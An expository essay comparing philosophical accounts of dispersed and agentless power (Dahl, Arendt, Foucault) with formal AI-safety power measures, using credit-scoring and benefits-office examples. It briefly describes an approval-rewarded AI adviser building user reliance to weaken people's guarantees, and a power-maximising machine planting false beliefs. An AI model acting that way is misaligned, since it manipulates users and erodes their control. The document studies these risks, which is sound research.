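# Dispersed and agentless power compared with agent-centred formal measures

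## The question and the terms it needs

Power, in its broadest sense, is the capacity to bring about effects that matter to people's lives. Theorists have long disagreed about where it lies. Many treat it as something a person or organisation has, as a ruler has power over subjects. Others hold that it runs through practices, institutions, markets and technologies, and need not belong to anyone. Researchers in AI safety have written formulas that calculate the power of a particular agent, human or machine. One of these, empowerment, measures it in units of information. But some dangers that concern the field involve no single powerful machine. In gradual disempowerment, for example, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one small role after another. Whether formulas about agents can describe such a loss depends partly on what power is.

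### A result that nobody decided

Suppose that twenty lenders of equal size serve a city, and their loan officers approve about 30 percent of applications from one poor district. One after another, the lenders switch to the same credit score, which they buy because it predicts defaults better and costs less than the officers' time. Each lender then approves 4 percent of the district's applications. For equally good reasons, employers in the city adopt a common ranking of job applicants, media feeds adopt a common way of choosing stories, and the benefits office adopts an automated eligibility test. Any of these bodies can truthfully tell residents who object that it made a sensible purchase. None of the lenders meant to cut the district off from credit, but none can restore its access alone. If one lender goes back to using its officers, the district's approval rate across all twenty rises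 from 4 percent to 5.3 percent.

The figures are invented, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that deciders who each choose sensibly can all end up worse off. The paper uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many deciders relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can use its own recruiters' list or buy an algorithm's list, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer.

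Suppose two firms are choosing among three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Recruiters list the candidates in the true order 60 percent of the time and otherwise shuffle them at random; the algorithm lists them correctly 63 percent of the time and otherwise does the same. If both firms rely on recruiters, each firm's hire is worth 1.320 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 1.344 and its rival's falls to 1.311. The rival then does better to switch too, which leaves both firms at 1.315. Both are now worse off than when they used recruiters, but neither gains by switching back alone. They are worse off because a mistake in a shared list affects both firms, whereas with independent lists one firm may hire a good candidate whom the other overlooked.

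The loss here is tiny. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalised the model to any number of firms and sources of advice, and showed that the best achievable total is at most twice what the firms reach when each pursues its own interest. This bound requires every source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

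Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that the harm to applicants is smaller than critics suppose (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). If three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, one candidate will be turned away whichever lists the firms use. Applicants can also still improve their chances under a shared algorithm, so long as it responds to things they can change, such as education. Only a very strict version, in which one firm forwards an applicant's scores to the next, removes the chance to learn from a rejection and do better. The point applies to the lenders too. Approvals fell because the score penalises the district, and sharing it only made the penalty uniform. But Hedden and Raghavan's defence mostly concerns a person's own place in the ranking, where a candidate who studies can move up and somebody else then moves down. The city's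 residents lack influence over the overall pattern of decisions.

### The everyday picture

The usual way to find power in such a story is to look for an actor who makes others do things. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, gave this idea its standard form, in which one party, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can bring about actions that B "would not otherwise do". A policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would do so anyway.

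Dahl turned the definition into a subtraction. Let w be something A might do and x a response by B. The amount of A's power is then

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w).

Dahl's example is a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a book over the holidays. The teacher threatens to fail him, and the chance becomes 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M can be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably leads his son to go swimming instead. M does not depend on what A intends, but Dahl required that A's act come before B's response and that some connection exist between the two.

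We can apply the subtraction to the lenders if we stretch the definition so that B is the whole lending market. Let x be the outcome that fewer than one in ten of the district's applications succeed. If any one of the twenty lenders drops the score alone, the success rate is 5.3 percent and x still happens, so each lender's M is zero. If any five drop it together, the rate reaches 10.5 percent and x does not happen, so M for those five is 1. Dahl allowed groups and other "human aggregates" to count as actors, so five lenders can be entered as A, but someone must first decide whether five firms that never consult one another are an actor at all.

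Later writers thought that this picture left out less visible ways of prevailing. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, added the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues, so that a grievance never comes to a vote. They were stricter than Dahl in one respect. If a trained soldier halts at a sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has power by Dahl's subtraction, but Bachrach and Baratz call the relation authority because the gun made no difference. The sociologist Steven Lukes added a third dimension, in which power shapes what people want and believe, against their own interests, and no conflict appears. He restates it in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue with the political theorist Clarissa Hayward. One can still ask who has the power in all three dimensions.

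### Dispersed, unintended and agentless power

Other writers, including the political thinker Hannah Arendt, doubt that the question always has an answer. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay for The New York Review of Books, Arendt wrote that in a fully developed bureaucracy nobody is left with whom one could argue or to whom one could bring a grievance. Yet she held that "the rule by Nobody is not no-rule", and that where all are equally powerless there is "a tyranny without a tyrant".

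*Dispersed power* works through many people, practices or institutions, with no one holding most of it. For example, the world's wheat farmers jointly determine how much wheat reaches the market, but each contributes almost nothing to the total. Bachrach and Baratz used the example of a farmer with a thousandth of one percent of the supply to warn against counting everyone who takes part in an outcome, however slightly, as having power over it. An investigator who does this will find dispersed power everywhere because they assumed it at the start.

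*Unintended power* has a holder who does not aim at the effect. In September 1992 the German central bank was keeping interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, and those rates helped to set off the speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira. Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, cites the episode as a case of unintended power, and the bank was easily identified as the holder.

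*Agentless power* is power that operates without any agent who holds or exercises it. Neither of the other two claims establishes this one. A national strike disperses power among thousands of workers who all intend its effect, and in the German case a single powerful bank had an effect it did not intend. So even if there were many lenders and none of them wished the district harm, that does not show that nobody holds the power over its credit. The holder might be any five of the lenders together, a regulator who could forbid the score, or the company that sells the score. Part of the disagreement is verbal. Guzzini accepts that some effects come from no particular agent, but would call these "governance" and keep "power" for agents.

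### The vocabulary of formal models

A formal model has to make such matters explicit, and it does so with a handful of terms. The benefits office can illustrate them.

An *agent* is anything that makes choices in the model, such as a claimant. The *state* is everything the model includes about the situation at one moment, for example "claim refused, appeal still open". An *action* is something an agent can do in a given state. In the example above, the claimant can appeal or give up. A *policy* here is a rule that assigns an action to every state, not a government policy. "Appeal every refusal" and "never appeal" are both policies.

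A model also has a transition rule and a behaviour model, which are easy to confuse. The *transition rule* gives the state that follows from the present state and everyone's actions, often as a probability, such as a one-in-four chance that an appeal overturns a refusal. The *behaviour model* describes how people act, given their goals and beliefs; for example, claimants who think appeals are hopeless do not file them. If the office abolishes appeals, the transition rule changes, but if claimants come to believe, wrongly, that no appeal ever succeeds, only the behaviour model changes. Successful appeals drop to zero in both cases. But a formula for what a claimant could achieve by choosing well gives a lower value in the first case and the same value in the second, although Lukes's third dimension covers this kind of false belief.

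Research on automated markets shows why the agents' policies and the transition rule need separate attention. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market in which language models make the shippers' choices. On the first day, the models agreed as closely as earlier theory predicted. Whether their agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, which the freight study reviews, language models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for differing, while human players varied their choices. A formal model should include such habits of choice in the agents' policies and the response of prices, capacities and ratings in the transition rule.

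The *probability of reaching a goal* combines all these parts. If the office grants 40 percent of claims at once, a claimant who never appeals has a 40 percent chance of a benefit, and one who appeals every refusal has a 55 percent chance, because a quarter of the remaining 60 percent succeed on appeal. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose account *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses, separates what people would get without doing anything, which is their luck, from what their own intervention adds. In this example luck supplies 40 percentage points and the appeal adds 15, so Barry would not credit the whole 55 percent to the claimant's power. A measure of the chance of success alone could rise if the office granted more claims at once, even if it also abolished appeals.

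The *bit* is the unit of information, equal to the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Two buttons that reliably produce different results let a person send one bit into the world, four buttons with four different results allow two bits, and in general n distinct results allow log₂ n. If all the buttons produce the same result, they carry no information. A borrower choosing among twenty lenders makes a choice of about 4.3 bits. If all twenty would refuse him and the model's state records only "loan" or "no loan", none of those bits reach the outcome. If the state also records which lender refused him, all 4.3 do, so the measure depends on what the modeller chose to record. Dahl thought there was no valid way to compare different kinds of power, such as a teacher's over ten students and a police department's over half the drivers who would otherwise overstay their parking,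 on one scale. Bits provide a common scale, but only by counting the results a person can bring about and ignoring what those results are worth to anyone.

### Two questions about names

An *agent-indexed measure*, such as Dahl's M, is a formula that gives the power of one named agent or set of agents in a given situation. One objection is that such a formula can't be applied to agentless power, which seems to offer no one to name. This objection conflates whether a measure must name someone who gained power with whether it must name someone who lost it, and the two questions may have different answers.

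In the lending case, the losers are easy to identify as the district's residents, whose applications have fallen from a 30 percent chance of success to 4 percent, but it is hard to identify a gainer because M is zero for each lender taken singly. Arendt's tyranny without a tyrant is more lopsided still, because everyone has lost the power to act and nobody has gained it. Hayward and Lukes, in their dialogue, likewise largely agree about who is subject to power but disagree about whether its source must be an agent. If some people can lose power without others gaining it, an agent-indexed measure may need to identify only the losers, and a fall in their figures would count as a finding even if nobody else's figure rose.

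Even then, it matters whether the name refers to a person or a group. Each of the three job candidates can study, move up the list and improve their chance of being hired, so each has some power over their own prospects. But they have no power, separately or together, over how many candidates go without work.

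## How agent-centred measures calculate power

The benefits office case is small enough to work through by hand with four agent-indexed measures. Suppose the office has refused a claim, and the claimant can appeal or give up. One appeal in four succeeds, and a claimant who gives up gets nothing. The measures give different figures for this claimant's power because each defines power differently.

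### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that does not refer to goals. Researchers who build artificial agents usually have to write a new utility function, which scores outcomes numerically, for each task. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted one function that would work for any agent that can sense and act. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as input and later states as output, and defined empowerment as the most information this channel can carry.

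Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, set out the calculation. It begins with entropy, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about a later state S before anyone observes it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that disappears when an observer learns the action A:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

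where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains. Empowerment is the largest value that I(A; S) can take over all the ways in which the agent could spread its choices across its available actions.

If the claimant appeals half the time, one case in eight ends with a benefit, and the uncertainty about the result is 0.544 bits. An observer who knows whether the claimant appealed still faces 0.406 bits of uncertainty on average, because an appeal may or may not succeed. The difference is 0.138 bits. Appealing 38 percent of the time maximises this difference, at 0.145 bits, which is the claimant's empowerment. This mixture of appealing and not appealing serves only to find the capacity of the channel, and Salge and colleagues point out that it differs from how an agent would actually behave.

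The formula is simpler when actions have reliable results. If an agent can bring about any of k distinguishable outcomes with certainty, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). The maximum is log₂ k, which the agent reaches by making the k outcomes equally likely. For example, a robot that can move one square in any of four directions on an endless grid has a one-step empowerment of 2 bits. Over ten moves it has more than a million possible sequences but can finish on only 121 squares, so its ten-step empowerment is log₂ 121, or 6.9 bits. A robot that has no idea where it started cannot predict where any move will take it, so its empowerment calculated from its own viewpoint is zero.

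To calculate this measure, the agent needs only the probabilities of the states its actions could lead to from where it is now. Salge and colleagues used the measure to drive agents in a simulated world of blocks. Agents with different bodies built noticeably different surroundings, although nobody had given them a task.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their measure, which they write in capitals, is the average score that an agent could achieve by acting as well as possible, where the average runs over many reward functions. Leaving aside a rescaling,

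POWER(s) = the average of V*(s, R) over rewards R drawn from a distribution D,

where V*(s, R) is the best total reward the agent can expect from state s if R gives the scores. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, summarises the theorem that Turner and colleagues proved with it: for most rewards, optimal policies prefer states with more reachable options. "Most" depends on D, however, and critics whom Oberman cites, among them Thorstad and Tarsney, object that the choice of D does the theorem's work.

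The benefits office example shows how much POWER can depend on D. Suppose D assigns one score to ending up with the benefit and another to ending up without it, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. A refused claimant who can appeal then has a POWER of 0.542. A refused claimant who cannot appeal has 0.5, as does someone whom the office pays automatically and who has nothing to decide. If D instead always scores the benefit 1 and its absence 0, the claimant who can appeal has 0.25, the one who cannot has 0, and the one paid automatically has 1. Random scores put automatic payment below the right of appeal, but these scores put it far above. The top score also comes entirely from what Barry calls luck. Oberman likewise objects, in more general terms, that a state which gives an agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER and no steering.

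Some comparisons hold whatever D is. The claimant who can appeal can still end up with nothing, like the claimant who can't, but can also get a one-in-four chance of the benefit, so no reward function could make the right of appeal a disadvantage. Oberman uses this idea to order situations without any distribution. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every pattern of future states and actions that the other offers. This partial order leaves many pairs unranked, such as Oberman's example of a wealthy person who cannot leave home and a poor person who can go anywhere. POWER and empowerment both turn the partial order into a single number, and on his account they can disagree only about the unranked pairs.

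### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They do not assume that anybody knows which goals a person actually has. For each goal g on a list of candidates, they calculate C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it. The person's power in bits is then

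log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the list and ζ (zeta) is a fixed exponent. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

The exponent matters when results are uncertain. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1^ζ + 1^ζ = 2, and they have 1 bit. Suppose instead that they can choose only which of two coins to toss. One coin leads to outcome W or X and the other to Y or Z, so the person can attain each of the four with probability one half, and the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. If ζ were 1, this would also be 2, and a choice between coin tosses would give as much power as a choice between certain outcomes. If ζ is 2, the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both situations, because one can tell from the result which of two actions the person took.

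Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from seven axioms. Four are fairly mild: the names of the goals must not matter, making any goal more attainable must increase power, a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which of them ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. Any measure that satisfies these four must apply some function f to the probability of attaining each goal, add up the results and transform the total. Under a fifth axiom, which they call reliability preference, power rises if a person's chance of attaining a less attainable goal falls and their chance of attaining a more attainable one rises by the same amount.

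This axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1. Take two goals with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, and shift 0.2 from the weaker to the stronger, which leaves 0.2 and 0.8. With ζ = 1 the sum stays at 1. With ζ = 1/2 it falls from 1.41 to 1.34. With ζ = 2 it rises from 0.52 to 0.68, as the axiom requires. In general, the function f has to curve upwards. The sixth axiom requires that delaying every goal equally never changes which of two states ranks higher. Only a power of C(g) meets this condition, and because f curves upwards, the exponent must be greater than 1. The last axiom requires that a person's power in two unconnected situations add up, which leads to the logarithm.

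The proof is only as persuasive as reliability preference. With ζ = 2, ten goals that a person has a 30 percent chance of attaining contribute 0.9 to the sum, less than a single certain goal. A school leaver who would rather have a fair chance at ten careers than the certainty of one might reasonably disagree with that ranking. Heitzig and Potham argue from symmetry that ζ should be exactly 2, though they do not prove it. If there are four possible outcomes, a person who can choose among them has 2 bits of power, and a person who faces one fixed outcome has 0. If each outcome occurs a quarter of the time whatever the person does, ζ = 2 gives −2 bits, so leaving the outcome entirely to chance scores as far below zero as complete control scores above it.

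Let the claimant's two goals be having the benefit and not having it. If the claimant pursues the benefit by appealing, the chances of achieving these goals are 0.25 and 1, and with ζ = 2 the claimant's power is log₂ 1.0625, or 0.087 bits. Power falls to zero if the office abolishes appeals. It also falls to zero if the claimant wrongly thinks appeals are hopeless, because C(g) depends on what the behaviour model predicts this person would do. The false belief would leave empowerment at 0.145 bits. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version separates what people try, which depends on their beliefs about others, from whether it works, which depends on what the others actually do.

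Human error also affects how much power a menu of options gives. Suppose a person tries to pick the item they want but sometimes errs, and errs more often as the menu grows. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person has the most power when the menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β measures how reliably they pick what they want. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 items, which give the person 2.4 bits of power. A menu of 100 items gives only 1.5 bits, although its empowerment is higher, at 6.6 bits compared with 4.2 for the 19-item menu.

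The measure's weakest point is probably its list of goals. A borrower who can be certain of achieving either "get a loan" or "go without" has 1 bit of power, but 4.4 bits if the list has a separate goal for a loan from each of twenty willing lenders. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen or manipulated list would distort the result, and they suggest deriving the goals from the model's states. They also warn that a machine built to raise the measure might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make their goals harder to attain.

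### Guaranteed value

All the figures so far assume that other parties behave in some predictable way. Oberman's measure drops this assumption for one party, an AI adviser that can send messages but do nothing else. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and otherwise they follow their own plan. The person's guaranteed value is

W = max over the person's plans, min over the adviser's messages, of the value the person obtains.

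The person picks the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the claimant values the benefit at 1 and plans to appeal. The worst adviser always recommends giving up, and the claimant follows this advice with probability ε. The guaranteed value is therefore 0.25 × (1 − ε), which falls from 0.25 for a claimant who ignores the adviser to 0 for one who always obeys.

Oberman's main addition is that ε changes with use:

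next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and nothing fades, a claimant who begins by ignoring the adviser follows it 52 percent of the time after seven reliance-building messages, and the guaranteed value falls from 0.25 to 0.12. An adviser that is rewarded for users' approval may have reason to send these messages, because reliant users question an answer less and rate it more highly. In one of Oberman's examples, such a message lowers approval slightly at first but makes up the loss later, so the adviser's best policy includes one in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen.

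The guarantee can fall even when nothing bad happens. Suppose the adviser always recommends what the claimant would have done anyway. The claimant appeals, wins a quarter of the time and loses nothing by listening, but at ε = 0.52 the guarantee is still only 0.12, because the claimant could not fully resist if the adviser changed its behaviour. Oberman intends this result, following the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one does. Readers who think power is about what people actually obtain will find that the measure understates the power of people with benign advisers.

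Oberman's proof that the guarantee never rises as ε grows assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, and that the person's own plan does not use the content of the messages. The second assumption excludes a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Oberman also connects the model to earlier theories of power, matching Dahl's "would not otherwise do" to the person's default behaviour, and Bachrach and Baratz's removal of options to the shrinking guarantee. The model does not cover Lukes's third dimension, because the adviser cannot change what the person wants.

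### How the measures fit together

Two of these quantities turn out to be linked. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, join them through a third, *goal revelation*, which is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who watched events could learn about what the person was after. They prove that

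a floor set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment.

Each step has an intuitive reason. Suppose that the candidate goals exclude one another and are equally likely. If people usually attain what they pursue, an observer can guess the goal by looking at which one came about, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts the rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events cannot reveal more than those actions carry. And the person's actual behaviour is just one of the possibilities that empowerment maximises over, so it cannot carry more than the maximum. (The empowerment in this chain is a generous version, which lets the person react to events and counts the whole path of states.)

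The chain does not hold in reverse, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two counterexamples. One concerns influence over things that nobody cares about. A person has three steps to enter one of four rooms, and there is also a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. Under one robot policy, the switches work and the doors stay shut. The person can flip any switch or wait at each step, so there are eight distinguishable actions, and empowerment over three steps is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. But the person can't reach any of the rooms, and since trying different doors makes no difference, events reveal nothing about which room the person wants. Under another policy, the doors work and the switches are frozen. The person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which makes 13 possible paths and only 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person can now reach any goal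 with certainty, and revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits. A robot told to maximise empowerment would still choose the first policy.

The other counterexample is an interface rewired so that every goal yields the wrong outcome. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each, and each button works 90 percent of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires are then swapped, each button produces the other outcome, and the person never gets what they want. An observer who knows about the swap can still read the goal from the result as well as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the floor from goal-attainment power falls from 0.531 bits to zero. The example assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button. Someone who worked out what had happened would press the other one and again succeed 90 percent of the time, so part of the loss comes from the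 behaviour model.

These cases are extreme by design. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random states in which neither problem could arise, and the measures still often disagreed. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state out of fifty in 57.8 percent of the simulated environments, and goal revelation and the attainment floor did so in 41.8 percent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a preprint that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention, found that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of the environments generated for the study.

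For practical use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a second floor on goal revelation, which a company could estimate from its records of how people use a system. It compares how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often they would attain a goal by chance. With four goals, one attained per session, and a 90 percent success rate, people's sessions must reveal at least 1.37 bits about what they wanted. At a 25 percent success rate, which is what chance alone would give, the floor is zero. They offer this as one way to monitor gradual disempowerment but advise against training a system on it, because that would corrupt the measurement.

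### Whose actions, which outcomes, and everyone else

Each of the four measures needs the same three choices from the modeller.

| Measure | Whose actions count | Which outcomes count | How everyone else enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The named agent's, spread so as to carry the most information | Every difference between later states that the model records | As fixed behaviour inside the transition rule |
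| POWER | The named agent's, chosen as well as possible for each reward | All states, weighted by the distribution of rewards | As fixed behaviour inside the transition rule |
| Goal-attainment power | The named person's, as the behaviour model predicts them for each goal | The goals on the list | Through the behaviour model and the transition rule |
| Guaranteed value | The named person's, under the plan with the best worst case | Whatever one utility function values | One adviser does its worst, and the transition rule covers the rest |

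These calculations do not require a powerful AI. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include a robot in their model, but before calculating a person's empowerment they average over the robot's actions in each state, which gives an ordinary transition rule for the person alone. The same step works if twenty lenders or a whole economy take the robot's place. Heitzig and Potham's formula can also be calculated when the robot does nothing.

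In a model of the lending case from the start, a resident of the poor district can make one application or none, and the lenders' behaviour is part of the transition rule. When the success rate drops from 30 percent to 4 percent, the resident's empowerment falls from 0.177 bits to 0.022. With "get a loan" and "go without" as the two goals and ζ = 2, goal-attainment power falls from 0.124 bits to 0.002. POWER, with both outcomes scored at random between 0 and 1, falls from 0.550 to 0.507. All three measures show the resident's loss, although Dahl's M is zero for each lender and no agent in the model is trying to reduce anybody's power.

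People can also lose power because of what other people do. Suppose a resident wants the local credit union to stay open, which will happen only if enough neighbours keep their savings there. If the neighbours' phones recommend a different bank and the neighbours move their money, the resident's chance of attaining this goal falls, even though the rules governing the credit union have not changed. Heitzig and Potham's formula represents the neighbours in its behaviour model, which averages over the goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham also combine individual figures into one for a population, but they leave for later work how much one person can affect what others are able to attain.

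Guaranteed value is the measure most sensitive to how the model treats everyone else. If the lenders' behaviour is part of the transition rule and a loan is worth 1, the shared score lowers the resident's guaranteed value from 0.30 to 0.04. If the modeller instead treats all twenty lenders like the adviser, as a party that might do its worst, the guaranteed value is zero under the shared score, but it was also zero before, because the loan officers could always have refused everyone.

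## Foucault on power exercised through practices

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) started from the daily routines of prisons, barracks, schools and hospitals, rather than from a named agent as the formal measures do. He asked how those routines shaped what people did and, eventually, what sort of people they were. His books are the best-known source of the idea that power is exercised through practices and need not belong to anyone, although they support only part of it.

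### Acting on what others do

In *The Subject and Power* (1982), Foucault asks how people exercise power and largely sets aside what power is. He distinguishes power from the capacity to use, change or destroy things, and from communication, though in practice the three usually go together. A power relation exists when some people's actions affect the actions of others, whether through threats, temptation, or making a course of action a little easier or harder. Foucault calls this shaping of the actions open to others "government", in the sixteenth-century sense in which people spoke of governing children, souls, families and the sick.

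Dahl's subtraction can handle much of this, since a teacher who makes an option easier raises the probability that a pupil will take it. But Foucault adds that power exists only over free people, meaning people who have several courses of action open to them. He distinguishes it from violence, which acts on a body. A slave in chains is therefore physically constrained but not in a power relation. The formal measures would give that slave almost no power and treat the chains as a severe loss of it. This is compatible with Foucault's claim, because the measures describe what the slave can do, while his term describes the slave's relation to the master.

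Sociologists have objected that Foucault's definition of power must be wrong because it excludes slavery. But it excludes only physical restraint, and most slaves worked and took orders without chains. In a 1984 interview, which Freyenhagen (2026) quotes in *A Minimum of Domination*, Foucault allowed that a relation could be completely unbalanced and still be one of power, so long as the weaker person could escape, kill the other or commit suicide. Lukes's third dimension of power, in which people come to want what suits the powerful, is a harder case for Foucault because such people may never resist, and he can only reply that they could.

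### Relays without a headquarters

In a lecture on 14 January 1976, Foucault said that nobody can appropriate power the way they might appropriate wealth. *Michel Foucault*, Hendricks's set of quotations for a philosophy course, includes the passage. Power passes through individuals, who are "always its relays" and can both submit to it and exercise it. Foucault recommended an "ascending" analysis, which starts from small local techniques and then traces how larger institutions took them up.

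The educator Batencour's scheme for French parish schools shows what Foucault meant by a relay. It made the best pupils officers. "Observers" recorded who left the bench or talked, "admonitors" dealt with children who hummed over their lessons, "visitors" called on the families of absentees, and "intendants" supervised all the other officers. An observer who watched classmates was therefore also being watched by an intendant. Foucault describes the scheme in *The Means of Correct Training*, a chapter of his book on the prison. He accepts that such a pyramid has a head but argues that the whole apparatus produces the power.

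Foucault's most disputed formula comes from the chapter on method in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where he calls power relations "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because the people who exercise power have aims, often explicit ones, and nonsubjective because the overall pattern does not follow from any individual's decision. Local tactics spread and support one another until they form a system whose logic is clear, though it may have no inventor. Foucault advises against looking for a headquarters, because in his view neither the governing caste nor the people who make the main economic decisions direct the whole network.

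The naval hospital at Rochefort, a port with many deserters, smugglers and infectious sailors, is a concrete example of power exercised through practices. *Discipline and Punish* describes how administrators began by locking up the medicines and recording their use. They then sought to verify the number and identity of the patients, and made them stay on their wards. Staff put a name on every bed and kept a register that the doctor had to consult on his rounds. Later they separated the contagious patients. The first steps protected the medicines, but the hospital eventually became a place where doctors could observe and compare individual patients. Lenders who buy the same credit score are in a similar position to the hospital's administrators.

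The philosopher Charles Taylor objected that a strategy without a strategist still needs explaining, and that the explanation must lead back to people's deliberate actions. The lending case can be explained this way, because the lenders' costs and the score's penalty account for the whole result. Rochefort can also be explained this way fairly well. But Foucault also writes that campaigns to control the birth rate drew support from the family precisely because it was unlike other institutions, and in his chapter on method he does not trace who used the family in this way or how.

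Sociologists also complain that the people in Foucault's account are too passive. If discipline has no centre, those who impose it must be pursuing some advantage of their own, and those who accept it may also have reasons. A pupil may put up with years of drill to get a qualification. Foucault does acknowledge such responses. He notes that nineteenth-century psychiatry classified homosexuality as a perversion, and that homosexual people then used the same medical vocabulary to demand recognition. But he says much more about the categories than about why particular people took them up.

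Foucault treats power as dispersed, but these passages do not show that he thinks it is agentless in the strict sense. He denies that anyone owns power or directs all of it. Yet he writes in *The Subject and Power* that we can speak of mechanisms of power only if we suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others".

### The steps of discipline

*Discipline and Punish* (1975) describes a change in how European institutions handled people. In the early seventeenth century, a recruiter looked for men who already had the bearing of a soldier. By the late eighteenth, the army could make a soldier out of a peasant. Armies, schools, hospitals and workshops developed similar methods, sometimes by copying one another and usually to meet a particular need, such as one created by an epidemic or the invention of the rifle.

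The disciplinary practices Foucault described began by giving each person a place. At a textile-printing works in Jouy, a building of 1791 held 132 tables in two rows, with a printer and an assistant at each. A supervisor walking down the central aisle could compare all 264 workers for speed, skill and diligence. The educator Jean-Baptiste de La Salle wanted schoolmasters to seat pupils by lesson and character, with an unruly child between two serious ones.

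Time was treated in the same way. Under one timetable for early nineteenth-century schools, children entered at 8.56, reached their benches at 9.00 and started on their first slate at 9.04. Military instructors divided up the movements themselves. Soldiers following an early seventeenth-century manual started with the right foot and kept to the drum, but a French ordinance of 1766 defined four kinds of step by length and duration, including a short step that covered one foot in one second.

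Once everyone had a place and a schedule, a supervisor could quickly see who was not keeping to them. At the École Militaire in Paris, pupils slept in separate rooms along a corridor, with an officer's quarters on each side of every group of ten pupils. The latrines had half-doors, so that the supervisor could see a pupil's head and legs, and high side walls, so that pupils could not see one another.

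Supervisors judged people by a norm as well as by rules. A criminal court asks whether an act broke the law, whereas a schoolmaster asked how far a pupil fell short of a standard, and could punish a child for failing to learn the catechism. La Salle's schools kept accounts in points, so a pupil who owed six points' worth of extra work could hand over a privilege worth ten and get four back. The École Militaire sorted its pupils by conduct, from the "very good", who wore a silver epaulette, to the "bad", who wore one of brown wool. Pupils could move up or down, so the ranking pushed them all towards the same model while recording how far each differed from it.

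The examination combined this ranking with close observation. The Brothers of the Christian Schools wanted a daily test and a further monthly one to choose pupils for the inspector. In hospitals, the doctor's round served the same purpose. The Hôtel-Dieu in Paris required one visit a day in 1661, and by 1771 it had a resident physician.

Every examination left a record. Clerks could use these records to work out averages for a school, a hospital or a town, and then compare any individual with them. Foucault says this made the individual a "case", someone officials could describe and measure, and then train, correct or exclude. In earlier centuries a written account of one's life had been a privilege of the powerful, but now children, patients and prisoners had files.

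Foucault argues that institutions used these methods to make people both more useful and more obedient, and that the training was complete when people began to supervise themselves.

### The empty tower

Foucault's main illustration of self-supervision is the Panopticon, a building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A ring of cells surrounds a tower. Each cell has an outer window, which lights the occupant from behind, and an inner one facing the tower. Solid side walls prevent inmates from making contact and plotting together. Blinds and angled partitions in the tower prevent shadows or gleams of light from revealing whether anyone is there.

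An inmate of the Panopticon can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone is watching from it. In his chapter on the building, Foucault concludes that surveillance can have permanent effects even if the watching is intermittent, and that the inmate "becomes the principle of his own subjection". It hardly matters who watches or why. The director's family, friends, visitors or servants could take a turn, whether out of duty, curiosity or malice.

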